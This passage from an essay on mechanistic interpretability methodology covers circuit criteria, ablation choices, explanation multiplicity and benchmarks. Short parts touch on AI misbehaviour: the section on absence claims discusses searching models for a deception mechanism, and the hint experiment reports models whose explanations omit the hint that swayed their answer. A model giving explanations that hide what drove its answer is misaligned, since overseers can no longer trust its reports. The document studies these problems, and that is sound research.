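*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices are there, but the network uses them to permute a small set of vectors. With five cards, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rearrangement of these vectors. Each neuron compares one vector moved by the first shuffle with one moved by the second. Adding up the comparisons gives the right answer the highest score, so the network doesn't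 need a separate step that multiplies whole matrices.

Wu and colleagues checked their account by turning it into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. The proof ran three times faster than testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't prove any useful bound using only the earlier explanations.

The failure to get a bound from the earlier accounts shows that they omitted something this kind of proof needed, which neither paper's own tests had revealed. The accounts could still be true, because a better proof might exist. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' explanation may be wrong for some of the 55% of networks without a 95% guarantee, or the proof may just be too pessimistic.

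Researchers still describe the episode differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two earlier mechanisms "mutually inconsistent", whereas Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say both accounts were partly correct. Both descriptions can be true, because two explanations can each identify real structure in a network and still make conflicting claims about how the network uses it.

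### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Nobody can check a language model on every possible input, so researchers need other standards for how much a circuit should cover. Wang and colleagues proposed three in their original study of the name task. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $X$ work normally:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs about as well as the model, i.e. $F(C) \approx F(M)$.
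- **Completeness.** The two still match after one removes the same heads from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$.
- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit matters. For each head $v$, there is some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's score substantially.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can supply the name on its own. A circuit that contains only A is faithful. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works because it has B. A complete circuit must therefore include B, even though removing B alone changes nothing.

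Minimality, by contrast, is a reason to leave out anything that seems redundant. Under Lan and colleagues' stricter version, removing any single part must make the circuit match the model less well. A circuit with both A and B fails this test, because either head can be removed without making the match worse. Wang and colleagues' version allows both heads, because B matters once A is removed. They could therefore justify including the Backup Name Mover Heads.

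Completeness is also hard to test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can't check them all and instead search for ones where the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues found some, so their circuit passed the first test much more convincingly than the completeness test.

All three criteria concern which heads to include. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, so a circuit could score perfectly even if nobody had explained what the MLPs do. The criteria also don't require an explanation of how each head works. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' account of addition covered all the main parts of the network but didn't explain how one of them multiplied.

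### Attribution graphs and substitute models

In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model answers a single prompt. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs whose latents are easier to interpret, then draw an *attribution graph* of how these latents affect each other and the output. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Replacing the latents for Texas with those for California changes the answer to "Sacramento".

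*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, reports that the substitute for a smaller model, run by itself, chose the same next token as the original about half the time. These figures measure different things, and neither measures how much of the model's behaviour researchers understand. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt and leaves out part of the computation.

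The graphs reproduce the model's output exactly only because the researchers add back the substitute model's errors on each prompt. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, so the graphs don't explain why a head attended where it did.

A substitute could also match the original model's outputs by computing them differently. For example, a clock network could replace a pizza network without changing any answers. Someone who studied the substitute would describe its steps correctly but be wrong about the original. Interventions on the original model, such as the swap from Texas to California, are therefore much better evidence than a high rate of matching outputs, but they test only the steps that the researchers change.

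Coverage was still limited in 2026, when the weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues found performed only as well as their small model had early in its training. Coverage also depends on what one counts. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained much of the variance but missed most of the true features.

### A partial success, a sketch or an error

A partial explanation could count as a success within its limits. A graph that correctly explains why a model answered "Austin" is still correct even if nobody can explain the model's response to the next prompt. Rejecting partial explanations would mean rejecting nearly everything the field has found.

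Machamer, Darden and Craver would call an account with missing steps a *sketch*, which later researchers should be able to fill in while keeping the rest. Much of the history of research on modular addition fits this description. The circles and frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found are still part of every later account, and Yip and colleagues filled in the missing step for one kind of network.

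The third possibility is that the gap hides a mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish incomplete explanations from confabulated ones, which don't correspond to anything inside the model. But an incomplete explanation and a mistaken one can look alike until someone examines the missing part. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices held up, but their account of how the network combines them had to be revised. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, something similar happened to the clock explanation.

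The cases suggest judging the parts of an explanation separately. Claims that researchers have tested directly, such as which frequencies a network needs, have held up well. Claims about a step inferred from its inputs and outputs have held up much less well, because several procedures could connect the same inputs to the same outputs. A paper that labels such steps as inferred gives readers a sketch, but if it calls the whole account complete, readers may rely on those steps as if they had been tested.

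### Claims that a mechanism is absent

A partial account can be enough to show that a model has a mechanism, but to show that it lacks one, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers also have to rule out that the mechanism is in the parts they haven't explained.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and that a search would find it a quarter of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If the search would instead find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Researchers therefore need to know how often their method detects mechanisms of the relevant kind. They can estimate this by testing the method on models with deliberately planted mechanisms, though ones that arose naturally might be harder to find.

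A mechanism can also be inactive during the tests. A researcher who watched only normal runs of GPT-2 small might have concluded that it had no backup for its Name Mover Heads. Tests could miss a mechanism that responds only to rare prompts in the same way.

Claims of absence are easier to support in small networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues base their claim that the clock doesn't occur on a theorem about a narrow family of networks and on measurements of hundreds of them. Proofs can also help because they cover every input. But a proof that a network combines pairs of shuffles with at least 95% accuracy still allows wrong answers on 720 of the 14,400 pairs, and a hidden mechanism might affect only one.

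## How the disputes change the evaluation of results

Suppose a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request. A researcher who counts any property that can be read from activations as a feature can conclude that the model has a refusal feature. A researcher who also requires the network to use that property needs more evidence, and one who wants to identify the mechanism of refusal needs even more. All three can agree about the data and still disagree about whether a paper has shown what it claims.

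### Three claims about refusal

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal inference. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one:

1. **Association.** Do the activations $h$ predict refusal? Researchers compare prompts that the model refused with prompts it answered, and check whether $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$ differs from $p(\text{refusal})$. If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable at this layer.
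2. **Intervention.** Does changing $h$ change refusal? Researchers set the activations to some value $h'$, run the rest of the network, and compare $p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h = h'))$ with the usual rate. If the rates differ, they can say that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions they tested.
3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer applies to that run of the model and not automatically to any other.

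A probe on the activations $h$ may predict refusal well even if changing $h$ has no effect on refusal. This can happen when something else affects both. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words, and this might affect $h$ but cause refusal by a route that doesn't go through $h$.

The claim "This is the refusal mechanism" goes beyond all three. To support it, researchers would need to show through interventions that the component matters, rule out other mechanisms that fit the same results, and show that the finding holds on new jailbreaks. On the philosophers' account of mechanisms, they would also have to explain how the parts work together to produce a refusal.

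Joshi and colleagues think papers often claim more than their evidence supports. An SAE's reconstruction error and the automatic labels for its latents are evidence only from the first rung of Pearl's causal ladder, association. Ablating a circuit provides evidence from the second rung, intervention, but doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone.

The third rung is easier to reach with neural networks than with people, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Interpreting that change is much harder. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers have to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

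### How the ablation changes the score

Even on the second rung, the answer depends on how researchers intervene. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices in an ablation, including whether to ablate a head's whole output or only its connection to one other part, what to replace it with, and which tokens to intervene on. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

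They then retested the name-task circuit, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating connections is arguably the fairer test, since Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit's connections. The score tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with an average, and when they ablated at every token instead of only where a part is inactive according to the circuit.

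A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit scores 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. If we score each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scoring each prompt first gave substantially higher scores, and that a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

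Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of connections, we should test it by ablating connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to explain. If we set the heads outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name next. If we set them to their averages over similar sentences, the averages already contain that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

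Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One connection carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection under that test, but it can omit the connection under a test that substitutes activations from another input, because the substitution changes nothing. An earlier study had used zeroing to define the true circuit and substitution to search for it. Its three search methods appeared to fail, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same test for both.

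Results also vary when the ablation method stays fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching every connection in GPT-2 small on many name-task prompts. A connection's effect varied a lot from one prompt to another. Researchers usually average such effects over a dataset and keep the connections above some cutoff, so a small difference in an average can change the circuit. For example, if the cutoff is 0.10, a connection that averages 0.11 might fall below it in a new sample, while one that averages 0.09 might rise above it. Faster methods that approximate the effects add more noise.

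### One task and 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many choices at once to see whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion. The motivation is legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit might seem to provide this.

The study covers only the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the ablation, the evaluation metric and the random seed, using only options from published implementations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly uses (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

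The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one method for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a statement, and 73.2% of the possible pairs of these statements differed. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of these analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale's most lenient standard for filing a statement with a regulator required at least 80% of analyses to agree.

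Mahale then held some choices fixed and compared the results with random circuits of the same size:

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, naming only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
| Random circuits of the same size, naming only the layers | 38.2% |

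None of the seven choices alone explains the disagreement. The metric matters most, and fixing the random seed reduces the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The discovered circuits contain information, because they agree more often than random circuits of the same size. Without controlling for size, the random circuits looked more consistent, but only because a large random circuit involves every head and MLP and so always produces the same statement.

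Differences in circuit size also distort the study's median overlap between pairs of circuits, which is only 4%. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A circuit with 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Given the sizes in Mahale's results, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whatever connections they contained. The low median is therefore weak evidence that analysts disagree about which connections matter.

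The disagreement among circuits of equal size is better evidence. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, 34–58% of same-size pairs led to different statements, depending on the size. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, all the circuits led to the same statement, which lowers the overall share to 27%.

Mahale considers the two most common statements contradictory, and they are if each is about where the model does the whole task. But the name-task mechanism has earlier and later steps, so a small circuit might contain the last step while a large one adds many connections from earlier layers. Each statement would then describe part of the same mechanism. Including more or fewer steps can't explain why circuits of the same size differ, though those circuits could still implement the same computation in different ways.

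To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They matched on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. That suggests the circuits aren't interchangeable. The test is less informative for the largest circuits, which matched on 92% of prompts. When two circuits are each right about 95% of the time, they would match on about 90% of prompts by chance, and the comparison depends on a few errors.

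The results might differ for larger models or other tasks. Mahale had planned a replication on a Pythia model but had not yet run it. The threshold also rejected far more circuits under some metrics than others, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the surviving analyses. The study gives every published option equal weight, but if some methods are clearly worse, competent analysts might stop using them and agree more often.

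### Audits of published claims

Readers could allow for these problems if papers stated what their conclusions depend on, but Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers rarely do. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For example, a researcher who patches a direction and concludes that the network uses it assumes that the patch didn't produce its effect through a normally dormant route.

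Lin and Liu first examined 10 prominent papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so partly. The two that clearly made the distinction were mainly critiques of existing methods.

This audit had one coder, who worked on papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of the papers, but an abstract can't show that a paper lacks one, so this finding adds almost no evidence. They also judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an argument,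 depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much the papers disclosed.

The audit can also lead to harsh judgments of papers that tested an assumption without calling it one. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some, but Lin and Liu classify the study as having no test that could have counted against its claim. A requirement to list assumptions would have made the test easier to notice.

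Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge whole families of methods by three scientific standards. A claim is *falsifiable* if a test could prove it wrong, *reproducible* if it holds up across runs and new data, and *predictive* if it tells us what the model will do in untested conditions. Their verdicts are:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
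|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck makes a model base its answer on concepts that experts have labelled. For instance, medical experts can correct a mistaken concept in an X-ray model and improve its diagnosis. But such concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

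These verdicts are broad judgements, not measurements, but they show how much the evaluation of a result depends on the standard applied. Probing arguably does best here, although it isn't mechanistic under any definition that requires a causal claim.

Lee and colleagues illustrate why reproducibility matters with a translation model that must choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the output masculine could then represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would show that the model is biased. The explanation has to hold on sentences where the two differ, such as one about a female doctor.

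### Favourable results that don't survive a control

Papers often support a claim with several kinds of evidence, but a claim can pass several tests and still fail another. The clock-time head that Quirke studied passed ablation, probing and repair tests but failed a fourth, because its activations didn't carry the requested computation into a different prompt.

Eight heads or groups of heads in three language models passed the first three tests while the model was processing the prompt, but none passed the fourth. For some, copying the activation did almost nothing, and for others it changed the output no more specifically than a control did. A researcher who requires only causal relevance would therefore accept all eight findings, while one who requires a portable instruction would reject them.

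The fourth test may be too strict for some purposes, because a head can do something useful that works only in its original context. The method can also miss signals that exist. It detected a known task signal in Qwen, raising the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the models lack the instruction the method failed to find.

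A good control has to match the claim closely. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The hint raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64–68 percentage points in three models. When asked to explain their choices, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the hint still influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

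In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which answer the hint had named ($R^2 = 0.95$), and intervening on it affected the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. When Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to scrambled labels in the same way, it reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which answer the hint named, and the rest didn't meet the standard Eftekharizadeh had set. Without the scrambled-label control, many researchers would take the first two results as evidence that the model was using the hint.

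One comparison in a fourth model did pass, but the intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, and that difference could also explain the result.

### What the proposed remedies take for granted

The proposals for improving standards overlap, but they start from different ideas of what makes an explanation good.

Lin and Liu would require researchers to say whether a paper makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or question each main assumption, and explain what would follow if those assumptions failed. They borrow the practice from economics, where people routinely judge causal claims by their stated assumptions. The requirement suits anyone who thinks a mechanism is a cause. Researchers who only describe a model could avoid it by dropping causal language, which would make their papers clearer. Lin and Liu accept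 that some researchers might respond with boilerplate.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and a system that tracks which claims depend on which evidence. Over time, the community would turn good practices into guidelines. Nobody has to commit to a definition at the start, but the proposal relies on experts eventually agreeing on one, or at least on which experiments are good. If most participants preferred causal definitions, their guidelines would probably favour those definitions. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, which would reduce this risk.

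Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as an estimate of which parts of the model matter on average over some population of prompts, and they recommend resampling the data, finding the circuit again each time, and reporting how much the results vary. Someone who wants to explain a single answer isn't estimating that average, and needn't worry if the circuit changes from prompt to prompt. Resampling also can't detect a method that makes the same mistake every time. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels address that problem, but only for claims that a particular variable affects the output.

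Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating every method on five dimensions and reporting all of them:

- *Attribution faithfulness* is how well a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions.
- *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.
- *Stability* is how little the result changes with the random seed, settings or wording of the prompt.
- *Causal validity* is whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
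- *Human interpretability* is whether people can use the explanation, for instance to predict the model's outputs better than they could without it.

This is the most inclusive proposal, since it covers both causal accounts and human understanding. But it leaves readers to decide how to weigh the dimensions against each other, and some scores depend on further choices, such as how many control behaviours to test. Specificity, for example, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and the controls. A head with an effect of 1 on the target and 0.1 on each control scores 0.91 with one control and 0.5 with ten. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics aren't the only correct ones and that their thresholds may be arbitrary.

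| Remedy | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Disclosing assumptions (Lin and Liu) | A mechanism is a cause, and evidence should single it out |
| Collaborative auditing (Lan and colleagues) | Experts can come to agree on good evidence |
| Resampling (Méloux and colleagues) | A circuit describes average effects over a population of prompts |
| Scrambled-label controls (Eftekharizadeh) | A variable matters only if its identity affects the output |
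| Five dimensions (Barez and colleagues) | A good explanation has several virtues, including usefulness to people |

### Can a benchmark be neutral?

A shared benchmark would let researchers compare methods without settling every definition first. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) offer one in *MIB*, with standard models, tasks and interventions, but they think anyone who builds a benchmark, themselves included, takes a position on what the field should care about. *MIB* tests whether methods can locate circuits and causal variables.

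For circuits, they found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they split it into two scores. Let $f(k)$ be the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers when it contains a fraction $k$ of the connections. Then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. The difference matters for the Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely. If leaving them out raises $f$ to 1.2, CPR improves but CMD gets worse. CPR therefore suits a researcher who thinks the mechanism consists of whatever helps the model succeed, and CMD suits one who wants to include everything that affects the behaviour.

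Planting a known circuit in a model does not avoid the choice of how to judge a method. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, patching every connection individually gave the best CMD on the name task in GPT-2, but came last on a model with a planted circuit, behind even a random choice of connections. It may have done badly there because it is slow and the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Still, the results show that testing whether a method reproduces a behaviour and testing whether it finds the intended parts can lead to opposite conclusions. Miller and colleagues also showed, using a compiled transformer, that even the intended circuit can depend on the type of ablation.

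The second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find the variables of a causal model that researchers wrote in advance. In Gemma 2, one such variable was the position of the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Averaged over layers, interchange intervention accuracy was 77% for distributed alignment search, 63% for ordinary neurons and 51% for SAE latents. Like the earlier comparisons between SAEs and probes, this is a fair test for anyone who already knows which variable they want, but a less fair test of SAEs as a tool for discovering unknown features.

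A low score can also mean that the researchers' hypothesis is wrong. Every method did badly at finding a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and the results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may store this variable nonlinearly or may not have it at all, in which case a method that fails to find it is working correctly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in finding causal variables in a competition that used the benchmark. People who allow features to be nonlinear can see this as progress, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution, because a flexible enough map can score well by doing the computation itself. Testing on new data helps, and Mueller and colleagues' private test set for the name task uses names that don't appear in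 the public data.

A benchmark can be neutral between methods that share a goal, but not between definitions that set different goals. Separate scores, like CPR and CMD, at least let people with different definitions use the same experiment. Anyone who combined the scores into a single ranking would have to decide how much each definition counts.
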